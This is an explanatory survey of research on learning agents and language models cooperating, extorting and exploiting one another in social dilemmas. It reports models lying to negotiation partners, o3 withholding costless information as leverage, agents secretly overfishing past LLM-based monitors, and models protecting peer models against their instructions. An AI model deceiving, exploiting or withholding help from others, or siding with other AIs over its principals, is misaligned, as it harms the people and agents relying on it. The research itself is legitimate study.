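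In *Multi-agent Cooperation through Learning-aware Policy Gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) let an improved version of LOLA predict several naive learning steps by its partner instead of one. Pairs cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but their payoffs collapsed when they looked many steps ahead. When the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 steps of look-ahead and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner. The original pair had done badly because each agent was trying to extort the other, not because they had gone back to always refusing. Two extorters earn nothing in the giving game for the same reason.

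Meulemans and colleagues attribute LOLA's success to a balance between two pressures. Predicting how its partner will learn moves an agent from refusal towards extortion, and facing a partner that won't give in to extortion then moves it towards cooperation. Both pressures are present with a short look-ahead because the predicted partner still resembles the real one. With a long look-ahead, the predicted partner drifts towards giving in, and only the pressure to extort remains. Adding the ordinary naive gradient back into the update improved the results.

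### Learning from a partner's history

The researchers' method, COALA-PG, works without access to the partner's policy or learning rule. The agent plays many games in a row against a learning partner, remembers all of them, and trains on the total reward. The partner's learning becomes part of the environment, and the agent learns by trial and error how its own behaviour affects that learning.

Assigning credit is difficult because a naive learner typically plays a batch of games in parallel and updates its policy once from all of them. In a batch of 100, punishing one refusal affects only about a hundredth of the update, but the updated learner then plays all 100 of the next games. A training rule that counts only later rewards in the same game misses 99 percent of the effect, whereas COALA-PG counts later rewards in all 100 games. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with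 an earlier method that gives too much weight to the current game, the whole group ended up defecting.

What COALA-PG agents learned depended on whom they trained with. When they trained only against naive learners, they learned extortion similar to Press and Dyson's. When two such extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative. In a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware ones extorted the naive ones and cooperated with each other, although nobody told them which kind they were facing. In a group of only learning-aware agents, everyone defected, because no agent could watch another learn and so discover that reciprocity was to its advantage.

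In these experiments, cooperation among learning-aware agents depended on the presence of naive agents they could exploit. If every company upgraded to learning-aware agents, that condition would disappear. But exploitation did not always leave the naive agents worse off. In a two-player game of picking apples and cleaning a polluted river, the naive agents did more of the cleaning but still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the earlier methods.

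A simpler approach is to make reciprocity part of the reward, as Zhou, Hong and Kao did with agents they called Reciprocators in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024). A Reciprocator estimates how much its partner's actions have raised or lowered its own return, then gets extra reward for affecting the partner's return in the same direction. Helpful actions therefore raise the partner's later return and harmful ones lower it, so an ordinary learner moves towards helping. The Reciprocator doesn't need a model of how that learner updates.

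### Rewarding an agent for its partner's exploitability

Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2023), in *Learning to cooperate against ensembles of diverse opponents*, reward an agent for making its partner exploitable, and the agent learns to reciprocate. They compute the bonus in three steps:

1. Take the agent's current policy.
2. Work out the best reply of a partner that cares only about its own payoff.
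3. Work out how much the agent would earn from the best reply to that reply. This amount is the bonus.

In the giving game, an agent that never gives or always gives gets no bonus, because its partner would refuse to give and there would be nothing to take. But in a long enough game, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to give every time, and an agent whose partner gives every time could refuse and collect 3 per round. Tit-for-tat therefore gets the largest possible bonus. The agent's full reward is a weighted average of this bonus and what it actually earns.

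Pairs of these agents always reached full cooperation. Against naive learners, an agent usually refused in the first round, reciprocated afterwards, and got a slightly higher payoff than full cooperation would give. Perera and colleagues also added ten agents with a fixed policy of refusing to a population of 20. The refusers exploited the original agents at first, but the original agents gradually switched to tit-for-tat, gave only to each other, and kept about two thirds of their earlier cooperation. In another game, where a single refusal moved both players to lower payoffs, the agents stopped exploiting naive learners.

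The training objective suggests that the agent's reciprocity is not concern for its partner, though an observer who saw only the reciprocity could easily mistake it for concern. The objective puts a value on having a partner that would keep giving without return. The partner is protected because the agent's refusals would teach it to stop giving, and it loses that protection if it stops learning.

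An agent can also influence a partner's learning for the partner's benefit. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, propose a coercive strategy that holds a learning partner to a good joint outcome unless the partner finds something better. They measure success by the partner's payoff, so the goal is to keep the partner from getting less than that outcome would give.

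### LASE, which gives to those who help

Kong, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, a 2024 conference paper, try to build generosity and self-protection into the same agent. Their method, LASE, lets each agent give away part of its reward at every step. The gift comes out of the giver's own reward, so the total doesn't change. The share that agent i gives to agent j is

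w_ij = [ Q_i(what j did) − average Q_i(what j might have done) ] / M

Q_i is agent i's estimate of its own future reward, given what everyone does. The average weights each of j's possible actions by how likely i thought it was, and keeps the other agents' actions fixed. M is the difference in Q_i between j's best and worst possible actions for i, multiplied by the number of other agents, which stops i from giving away more than it has. If the result is negative, the share is zero.

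The agent has to predict j's action without seeing what j sees. One network estimates j's observation from the agent's own. A second network, which learns from the agent's own rewards and experience, predicts what j would do given that estimate. Kong and colleagues call this perspective taking.

In the giving game, if A expects B to give with probability p, A shares a fraction 1 − p of its reward with B when B gives and nothing when B refuses. An exploiter therefore gets nothing, but so does a partner whose gifts A fully expects. When a gift arrives, A hands over 80 percent of its reward if it expected the gift with 20 percent probability, and 10 percent if it expected the gift with 90 percent probability. LASE rewards help that exceeds expectations, so the most reliable helpers receive the smallest shares.

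This limits how cooperative two LASE agents can become. Suppose both give with probability θ and predict each other correctly. By the paper's update rule, the incentive to give more often is b − c − bθ, which is zero at θ = 1 − c/b. In the giving game, the agents therefore settle on giving two thirds of the time, and each earns 1.33 per round instead of 2. Kong and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2, for which the same formula gives 83 percent. Their trained agents, which also remembered the previous round, cooperated about 93 percent of the time.

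A selfish partner that knows the rule also has a reason to be unpredictable. If B never shares its reward, A learns to stop making gifts in the game itself, but still passes on part of the reward it gets from B's gifts. If B gives in a share g of rounds, it gives up 1 and gets back 3(1 − g) for each gift. B does best with g = 1/3, which earns each agent 0.33 per round. LASE keeps A from losing anything here, but the two agents miss most of the possible gains from giving.

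### How LASE did against exploiters

Most of the tests used Cleanup, in which four agents pick apples that grow only if someone removes waste from a river. When all four used LASE, one agent did all the cleaning and picked no apples, and the other three rewarded it with gifts. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, the group scored 0.80. Agents trained to maximize the group's total reward got a higher total but scored only 0.50, because two of them got nothing.

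Kong and colleagues then put one LASE agent with three partners that followed fixed rules. One always cleaned, one always picked apples, and one acted at random. LASE gave the cleaner a larger share of its reward than the apple picker, which shows that it can tell a helper from an exploiter. The result is weaker evidence that LASE can protect itself, because giving a partner a smaller share reduces only the gifts that partner receives. If the LASE agent cleans the river itself, a partner that only picks apples still benefits.

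The more demanding test paired one LASE agent with three selfish learners. A group of four selfish learners earned almost nothing. With LASE in the group, gifts led one of the three learners to start cleaning, while the LASE agent and the other two picked apples. An agent trained to maximize the group's total reward raised that total by about as much, but it did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing. LASE benefited from cooperation without doing the cleaning, though the three learners were only following their rewards and did not try to manipulate the gifts.

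LASE also treats a partner that is unable to help the same as one that refuses. If a flatmate with a bad back never cleans, a LASE agent learns to expect that and gives the flatmate nothing, the same as it gives someone who refuses to clean.

### Inequity aversion and learned incentives

Hughes and colleagues brought inequity aversion to learning agents in 2018. An inequity-averse agent subtracts one penalty from its reward when it earns more than others and another when it earns less. In a single round of the giving game, refusing while the other gives puts the agent 4 units ahead. If it subtracts more than a quarter of that lead, it prefers to return the gift. Giving to a refuser puts it 4 units behind, so it refuses too. The agent therefore prefers to match its partner's choice without any memory of earlier rounds, but mutual refusal remains an equilibrium because both earn the same. The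 agent also has to see what others earn, so a partner can attract help by hiding its income.

Agents can also learn which of each other's actions to reward. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduced LIO, in which an agent learns an incentive function by tracking how the rewards it gives affect what the recipients learn. This applies LOLA's idea to rewards. Kong and colleagues object that LIO changes the game, because it doesn't deduct what an agent gives from that agent's own reward.

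They compared these methods in larger versions of two games, each with eight agents. In the snowdrift game, an agent that removes a snowdrift loses 4 reward, and every agent gains 6. The table lists total rewards.

| | LASE | Inequity aversion | LIO | Selfish learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 56.5 | 20.8 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Snowdrift | 232.6 | 227.8 | 20.3 | 135.0 |

LASE does much better than inequity aversion in Cleanup, where a cleaner gets nothing directly from its work, but the two methods are nearly equal in the snowdrift game, where an agent that removes a drift also benefits. All the agents in each group used the same method, so the totals don't show which method would do best among exploiters.

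### Time horizons that keep cooperation stable

Selfish learners can sometimes sustain cooperation without gifts or opponent shaping. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when this happens for Q-learning agents, which estimate the value of each action in each situation and usually take the one with the highest estimate. They call a pair of policies stable if every action the policies prescribe is strictly better than the alternatives, given how the other agent will respond. The discount factor γ, the weight on later rewards, plays the same role as w.

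Grim trigger is stable if γ exceeds c/b, which is one third in the giving game. A player using win-stay, lose-shift gives after both players made the same choice and refuses after they made different ones. If one player refuses once, both refuse in the next round and then return to giving. In the giving game, the refusal gains that player 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if γ exceeds one half. In general, the threshold is c/(b − c). In the game used to test LOLA, this threshold is 1, so no discount factor would be high enough.

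Tit-for-tat is not stable in this sense. When γ is above c/b, the best reply to it is to give every time, so a learner has no reason to keep the part of its policy that punishes refusals. Grim trigger also becomes unstable when γ is high and agents rarely explore. Win-stay, lose-shift is more robust, and agents in the simulations learned it reliably, but it is easier to exploit than tit-for-tat. Against a partner that never gives, it gives in every other round. Over a game with w = 0.9, it loses 5.3 on average, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat. A learner would eventually change its policy, but a fixed copy would keep losing.

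Reputation can sustain cooperation even when partners keep changing. Geng and colleagues find that if agents refuse to help those with a bad reputation, and can see a partner's reputation with probability q, cooperation is stable when the discount factor γ times q exceeds c/b. In the giving game, if partners see an agent's reputation only half the time, the agent needs a discount factor above two thirds for cooperation to be stable.

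### Exploration and learning rates

Learners can also appear to cooperate because they haven't tried the alternative often enough. In the single-round giving game, where refusing is always better, Geng and colleagues found that Q-learners with optimistic initial estimates can keep giving most of the time if they act at random in less than about 42 percent of rounds. With more exploration, they discover that refusing earns a higher reward and stop cooperating. A high rate of giving during training doesn't prove that giving is in the learners' interest.

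Exploration can help agents learn to cooperate when their actions affect a shared environment. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation keeps the environment prosperous. Moderate exploration weakened the agents' preference for defecting, which kept the environment prosperous and made cooperation more valuable. For agents that cared enough about the future, it could make cooperation the only outcome that learning settled on.

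In a game where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, the agents in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* escaped defection faster when they learned from smaller batches, because chance had more influence on each update. The same randomness can also make them stop cooperating, so they spend more time cooperating only if cooperation is also the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

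Wolfe and Plotkin found that differences in learning speed can decide whether selfish agents learn to cooperate. They simulated 2,500 selfish agents with random starting policies. Each agent repeatedly adjusted its policy in the direction that most increased its payoff against the whole population. When all the agents learned at the same rate, they all ended up refusing to cooperate, but when the rates varied widely around the same average, the population reached generous tit-for-tat.

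The explanation is how much more likely a partner is to give after a gift than after a refusal. If this difference is greater than c/b, the giver gains overall. Among random policies the difference averages zero, so at first every agent becomes less forgiving. Fast learners also become less willing to return gifts, but slow learners keep much of their willingness until forgiveness has almost disappeared. If enough slow learners remain, agents then gain by giving, and the others learn to reciprocate. Forgiveness rises to about 1 − c/b, which would be two thirds in the giving game, because above that level partners would no longer have a reason to give.

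Slow learners in Wolfe and Plotkin's model have a similar effect to the naive agents in Meulemans and colleagues' mixed groups, since cooperation in both cases depends on some agents adapting differently from the rest. But Wolfe and Plotkin's agents cannot look ahead and do not model one another's learning. The model also gives every agent the exact direction of improvement, which real learners have to estimate from noisy experience. In the model, a population with varied learning rates can recover cooperation after a disturbance, and Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population with a single learning rate cannot.

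## What language-model agents do when others can take advantage

Language models start with habits from human text and earlier training, whereas most learners in these simulations start with random policies. Language models also usually act under written instructions. When one helps another agent, it may be giving weight to that agent's interests, expecting a return, or doing what its prompt asks. Experimenters can partly distinguish these explanations by removing the return or the instruction and checking whether the help continues.

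### What ordinary training leaves of cooperation

Trust-and-Split is the hardest of the three games that Piche and colleagues used. Two agents divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each agent holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If together they ask for more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. The agents average 50 each per round if they tell the truth and let the one with the winning hand take all the coins, and 27.5 if both always ask for everything.

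Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still told the truth about their hands, but each then asked for all the coins. They lost their generosity in training but probably stayed honest because an agent loses nothing by telling the truth when neither side acts on what it hears.

The researchers also trained agents on the sum of both rewards, the closest these experiments come to concern for a partner. These agents averaged 49.9 with each other but only 17.5 against greedy agents, less than the 27.5 they would have earned by being greedy too. An agent that gave up only coins worth more to its partner would have averaged 25, so these agents must also have given up coins worth more to themselves.

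A model can be exploitable without this training. Piche and colleagues set GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, to low reasoning effort and trained a much smaller Qwen model against it. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to gain more and more by exploiting the large one. One of its methods was falsely claiming that scissors beat rock, which would have made the coins worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for less. In the exchange that the paper reproduces, it reasoned about the arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be lying. GPT-5 nano fell for the same trick in a single run.

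### Making help depend on how the partner behaves

To train agents that cooperate without being exploited, Piche and colleagues adapted a form of opponent shaping called Advantage Alignment. It avoids LOLA's costly derivatives and works as follows:

1. The model plays many games against itself or, half the time, against a saved earlier version. The games come in groups that share the same random events, such as the hands.
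2. For each round, the researchers work out each player's advantage, which is how much more the player earned from then on than in the other games of the group. Since the hands are the same, a lucky deal gives no advantage.
3. They add up the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones.
4. They multiply that sum by the partner's current advantage and add the result to the agent's own current advantage.
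5. Training makes the agent's move more likely if the total is positive and less likely if it is negative.

For agent 1 in round t, the total is

A¹ₜ + β · γ · A²ₜ · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ · A¹ₖ, summed over earlier rounds k

where A¹ and A² are the two agents' advantages, β sets the strength of the added term and γ discounts older rounds.

Suppose A and B play the giving game and each gives half the time. If we count only the previous round and ignore later ones, a gift from A has an advantage of −0.5 for A and +1.5 for B. Ordinary training uses only the −0.5, so it discourages every gift. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If both agents gave last time, A did 1 better than average, and the total for another gift is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.7. If A gave and B refused, A did 2 worse than average, and the total is about −2.9. Training therefore encourages A to give after a gift and refuse after a refusal, which is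 tit-for-tat.

The partner's advantage counts in A's favour only when A itself has been doing well. Advantage Alignment therefore trains reciprocity, not concern.

The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. All the agents are versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum-of-rewards and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
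| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with its own kind | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and sum-of-rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment gave up only a little against greedy agents. Two of its eight training runs ended in greedy play, which may explain why it appears, on average, to take advantage of unconditional cooperators. If those two did as well against cooperators as other greedy agents do, the other six averaged about 43, as did their partners. The same correction for Split No-Comm, a game about dividing hats, books and balls without messages, gives averages of about 131 for Advantage Alignment and 114 for the cooperator. In that game, even the agents that did not become greedy took more than an equal share from partners who never refused.

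The method is also fragile. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most reward. The test shows that reciprocity can withstand an opponent's training, but not that the reciprocal agent would stay reciprocal if its developer kept training it for its own reward. An agent that meets only cooperative partners has little reason to keep its habit of refusing uncooperative ones.

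Some evidence suggests that good behaviour can outlast later training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) rewards models for beneficial traits and reports that the improvement carries over to other situations. It also describes earlier work in which some gains in alignment persisted through further reinforcement learning. However, a trait that generally survives further training may still disappear when training rewards the model for giving it up, as the selfish version of Trust-and-Split does.

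### Steering a partner that is still learning

An agent that keeps learning from its dealings with others can also learn behavior that lets them exploit it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of small language models (Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters) in repeated games. One agent, an ordinary learner, saw the previous round and updated after every 20 rounds to raise its payoff. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of all earlier outcomes. It updated only after five of these 20-round stretches, based on its total payoff, so it could learn how its moves affected what its partner learned.

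| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The prisoner's dilemma here is the giving game with 1 added to every payoff. In the giving game's units, the shaper earned 2.96 per round and its partner lost 0.90, so the partner gave almost every time and got almost nothing back. Press and Dyson's extorter earns only 2.4 in the same game. The shaper took more by changing its behaviour as its partner learned. It first cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady long enough to keep the partner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it again.

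The partner would have done better by refusing, but by then it probably refused too rarely to learn this. Starting out less cooperative didn't protect it. Partners that initially cooperated about 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time all ended up with less than 0.1 in the paper's units. Extra memory alone did not explain the result, because both agents still ended up refusing when the researchers gave one ordinary learner a count of earlier outcomes within each stretch of play.

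In the stag hunt, both players get 4 if they hunt a stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing. Ordinary learners usually hunted hares, which are worth less but don't carry that risk. The shaper got its partner to hunt stags, and both gained. It was just as selfish as in the prisoner's dilemma, but in this game the best outcome for the shaper was also the best for its partner.

The researchers then raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6. Both agents now cooperated nearly all the time, and the partner earned 2.86. But when the researchers instead rewarded the shaper for the sum of both payoffs, the shaper cooperated and its partner defected.

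As in the repeated giving game, too much concern for the partner removes the threat to refuse. With the bonus, a shaper facing a partner that refuses gets 1 by refusing and 0 by cooperating, so refusing is still in its interest. With the sum, it gets 2 by refusing and 4 by cooperating, so it loses 2 each time it refuses.

These results all come from one small model choosing between two single-word moves, without conversation. They show that an outsider can steer a language model as it learns, just by playing against it, but not how easily anyone could steer a larger model that learns in other ways. A model that doesn't learn from its partners can't be steered this way, but someone can still train an exploiter against it, as happened to GPT-OSS-120B.

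### Withholding help that costs nothing

In all of these games, an agent that helps gives something up. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that sacrifice to see what language models do when self-interest gives them no reason to refuse. Ten copies of a model work in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each always has two tasks, each task needs four pieces of information, and other agents hold most of the pieces. A public directory lists who has what. An agent gives up nothing by sending a piece, and it keeps a copy. Every agent has instructions to cooperate and maximize the whole system's revenue, but only the agent that submits a task gets the revenue for it.

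A poor result could mean that agents don't answer requests or that they don't ask properly. The researchers separated the two by automating one side at a time. If the system sends all the requests, any shortfall should come from agents failing to answer, whereas if it answers every request truthfully, the shortfall should come from agents failing to ask or to submit finished tasks. The last three columns show results for three changes to the original set-up. All figures are percentages of the 204 tasks that a simple program completes by always asking, answering and submitting.

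| Model | Original | Requests automated | Answers automated | Explicit steps | Bonus for sharing | Less visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
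| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well when the system answered other agents for them, but very badly when they had to answer themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models withheld help. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, answered others readily but was poor at asking. Across the eight models, performance was not clearly related to general capability (correlation 0.16), so the title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less rests mainly on comparisons such as o3 with o3-mini.

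A modest rate of unanswered requests can cause a large shortfall. When requests were automated, o3 answered 62 percent of them. If each of a task's four pieces independently has a 62 percent chance of arriving, all four arrive only about 15 percent of the time.

The evidence of deliberate withholding is strongest for o3. Yadav and colleagues searched the private notes that agents wrote before acting and found language about withholding, leverage or putting their own tasks first in 39 percent of o3's notes. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game was for sale. The search also counted harmless uses of the word "leverage", but it found almost no such language in the notes of Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. So o3 seems to have treated sharing information as a trade, and this reciprocity made no sense when agents lost nothing by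 sharing.

For o3-mini, the case is much weaker. Only 0.1 percent of its notes contained such language, and it answered 95 percent of requests in the original set-up. Its output collapsed only when the system began sending requests on everyone's behalf. The share of tasks it submitted when it had all the pieces also fell, from 95 percent to 61 percent. Deliberately withholding information from others would not explain why it left its own finished work unsubmitted. The stream of automatic requests may have been more than it could handle.

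### Instructions, bonuses and a hidden scoreboard

The explicit steps, one of the three changes, told agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as possible. GPT-5-mini doubled its output with these steps, even though the payoffs stayed the same. An agent determined to withhold what others requested would probably not have improved so much, so the gain suggests that GPT-5-mini had not worked out what the general instruction to cooperate required, or had given it little weight.

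The bonus paid the sender 1,000 dollars for each piece it shared, a tenth of what a task was worth. It nearly tripled o3's output, while the explicit steps raised output by 83 percent. That fits an agent that responds more to its own payoff than to the group's. But much of the gain from the bonus came from o3 submitting more of the tasks it had completed, which the bonus did not pay for. The share it submitted rose from 45 to 77 percent, while the share of requests it answered rose only from 60 to 69 percent.

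In the limited-visibility condition, the researchers hid other agents' revenue, the public system messages and each agent's record of its own earlier notes. GPT-4.1-mini doubled its output from a very low level, while Claude Sonnet 4's output fell 15 percent, though its results varied a lot from run to run. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing others' revenue makes some models competitive. Since they hid three things at once, the improvement could also have come from shorter prompts.

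Even the best results here are evidence of obedience more than concern, because the prompt asked for cooperation. Sharing also required no sacrifice, so a model that shares freely with these agents could still stop once sharing leaves it worse off.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested whether agents help others when doing so uses turns they could spend on their own tasks. The agents could do unrewarded favours for a requester while working. With 15 turns per task, they did favours in 86 percent of cases. With eight turns the rate fell to 43 percent, and with four turns to zero, although the agents still completed 98 percent of their own tasks. Adding an instruction to help where possible raised the four-turn rate to 87 percent. The agents could therefore have helped within four turns, but without the instruction they helped only when they had turns to spare.

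Prompt wording can remove help as well as restore it. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model divide a sum of money with another player, changing only whether the prompt describes the decision-maker as generous or selfish. The paper uses this contrast to look for internal features linked to giving, concentrates on 2,048 of them (0.024 percent of the total), and tests whether changing such features alters what the model gives. This could eventually help distinguish a lasting disposition from a role assigned by the prompt.

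Some experiments instruct models to pursue only their own gain. In the game with punishment in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), the prompt tells each of four players that its only objective is to maximize its own score. Each token a player puts in the common pot returns 0.4 to every player, including the contributor. A model that follows this prompt should contribute only if it expects to gain more than it gives up, so its contributions are not evidence that it cares about the other players.

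### Populations of language models

In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a donor game over ten generations. The top half of the agents in each generation survived and advised the newcomers, who wrote their own strategies. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation grew among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not reliably grow with Gemini 1.5. But selection may not have caused these trends. If a model tends to write slightly more generous strategies each time it rewrites them, giving will increase even if the survivors are chosen at random. The 2026 study therefore adds a neutral condition for comparison, and doesn't tell its agents the rules of their market, so they can't plan around them.

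Agents that know the rules can give for purely selfish reasons. In the repeated donation games of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents hear gossip about one another. One DeepSeek model gave, explaining that refusing would save it 1 now but that a bad reputation could later reduce what it received from 5 to 0 per round. That reason would no longer apply if there were no gossip or if the model were told that this was the last round.

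*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) put language-model agents with different moral types into simulated societies. Agents that helped only reciprocators did best when types were visible, but agents that helped everyone did best when types were hidden. The theory predicts that hidden preferences favour the selfish among strangers who meet once, whereas these agents could build reputations. Reciprocators sometimes refuse to help, and others can mistake this for selfishness. By helping everyone, even at a loss early on, an agent avoids this mistake and gains a good reputation sooner.

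Exploitation does more damage when agents share a resource, because one agent's greed harms everyone. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) tested this in GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource such as a fishing ground. Groups of cooperators kept the resource stable for all 12 rounds. Adding uncooperative strategies, such as building up trust and then secretly overfishing, made the resource collapse within one to seven rounds. The published version adds that defences based on language models detected some of these strategies but largely missed others. The cooperators' success among themselves is therefore weak evidence that their cooperation would survive attempts to exploit it.

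How well a group tolerates selfish members also depends on how quickly its shared resource grows back. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared altruistic, selfish and mixed groups whose members could punish one another. Altruistic groups did best when the resource grew back slowly. When it grew back quickly, mixed groups sometimes did better. Altruistic prompts did not make up for poor planning in groups of smaller models, which soon used up a scarce resource whether prompted to be altruistic or selfish.

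Punishment could protect cooperators if agents used it against those who take without giving. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents pay to penalize others after seeing what each had contributed to a common pot. Its 32-billion-parameter model aimed its penalties at low contributors. But in models of every size, the amount of punishment an agent received in one round barely correlated with the amount it dealt out in the next (between −0.13 and +0.12), so the agents showed little sign of adjusting to how others had treated them. Some models did respond to wording, contributing most when the prompt called the penalty "punishment" instead of a "deduction" or a "fee", even though the payoffs were identical.

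Differences between models are sometimes consistent across studies. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that o3-mini and some other models put themselves first until a message board exposed them to social norms, while Gemini-2.5-Pro and the DeepSeek models favoured the group even when this left them worse off. Gemini-2.5-Pro also came first in Yadav and colleagues' company. Extra reasoning doesn't reliably make models more cooperative. In the public goods games of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models trained to reason contributed less than others.

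### False appeals and broken promises

An agent that helps those in need has to decide whom to believe, because claims of need can be false. The small model that lied about scissors and rock got more coins by falsely claiming that they were worth more to it. Nobody had told it to lie, but its training rewarded whatever made the other side concede.

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) uses a more direct appeal, in which one model plays a fundraiser and tries to persuade another to donate to either one person in need or a group in a humanitarian crisis. The prompt lets the fundraiser make up the story but forbids it to deceive, and these instructions seem hard to reconcile if the fundraiser presents the story as true. Only the fundraiser for a single person may appeal to reciprocity, so the two versions differ in more than the number of people in need. A donation here shows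 that an appeal can persuade a model, but not that the model can tell real need from invented need.

Models also deceive each other without such instructions. In the sustainability game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announce their next attack and sometimes mislead others even when the prompt doesn't allow lying. Explicit permission made deception more common, mostly through bluffs and diversions rather than direct betrayal. *When Agents Lie* compared agents' public announcements with their private plans. In the games with the most deception, more than 90 percent of broken announcements already contradicted the agent's private plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments while others treated them as empty talk, which led to payoff gaps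 of up to 5 points that lasted all ten rounds. Partners that merely interpret the rules differently can therefore exploit a model that keeps its word and expects others to do the same.

Deception isn't a reliable sign of selfishness. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, gave GPT-5.4 agents goals in a resource-gathering simulation without mentioning strategy or deception. Agents whose goals were fully aligned sent deceptive messages 28.65 percent of the time, compared with 21.65 percent for agents with competing goals. An agent that stopped helping any partner it caught lying would therefore abandon many that shared its goals.

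A model's user may also want it to deceive another model. In one scenario from *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a user wants an assistant to write a program that asks a model which charity should receive 1,000 dollars and falsely promises that the money is real. The researchers check whether the assistant makes the honest version of the program the default. An assistant that does so departs from its user's request, but it may be protecting the other model or just avoiding helping with any deception. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that models protected other models even when this went against their instructions, so concern for peers can conflict with duties to users.

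## Whether concern lasts when others cannot reciprocate

In the repeated giving game, B can hold A to its side of the exchange only if A would be worse off without B's gifts. Suppose A becomes far more capable than B and can get what B gives it with little effort. If B does a chore that A could do with half a unit of effort, the gift is worth 0.5 to A, however hard B worked on it.

Let v be what A gains from the most that B can return in a round. A self-interested A keeps giving to a grim-trigger partner only if w, the chance of another round, is at least c/b. With v in place of b and c = 1, that condition becomes

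w · v ≥ 1.

With w = 0.9, v must be at least 1.11. If v is below 1, the cost of A's own gift, A loses in every round of mutual giving, so more rounds add to the loss. At v = 0.5, A loses 0.5 a round while B gains 2. The exchange still creates value overall, but a self-interested A ends it.

B can put this off by giving more. If one gift from B is worth 0.5 to A, B could offer five gifts for every two from A, which leaves A ahead by 0.5 and B by 1. But once a gift from B is worth less than a third of a unit to A, B would have to give up more than the 3 units it gets in return. Threats also stop working once B can no longer hurt A.

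If A cares only about its own payoff, an accurate model of B's capability lets it stop giving when B cannot reciprocate. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be able to return 3 or nothing. Each gift then brings back an expected 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so A gives. When A learns that B cannot return anything, it stops, so B had been receiving gifts only because A was uncertain. If A cares about B, the same estimate is a reason to help. As in a single round, A gives to a B that returns nothing if A puts a weight above one third on B's payoff.

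Greater capability can also reduce what an agent loses by helping. If A loses only 0.003 by giving and B still gains 3, a weight of just over 0.001 on B's gain is enough for A to give, so even slight concern might protect the weak. However, A's loss includes whatever else it could have done with the same resources, and a more capable agent may have more uses for them. An agent with no concern for others still gives only what it expects to get back.

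### Whether training would produce kindness

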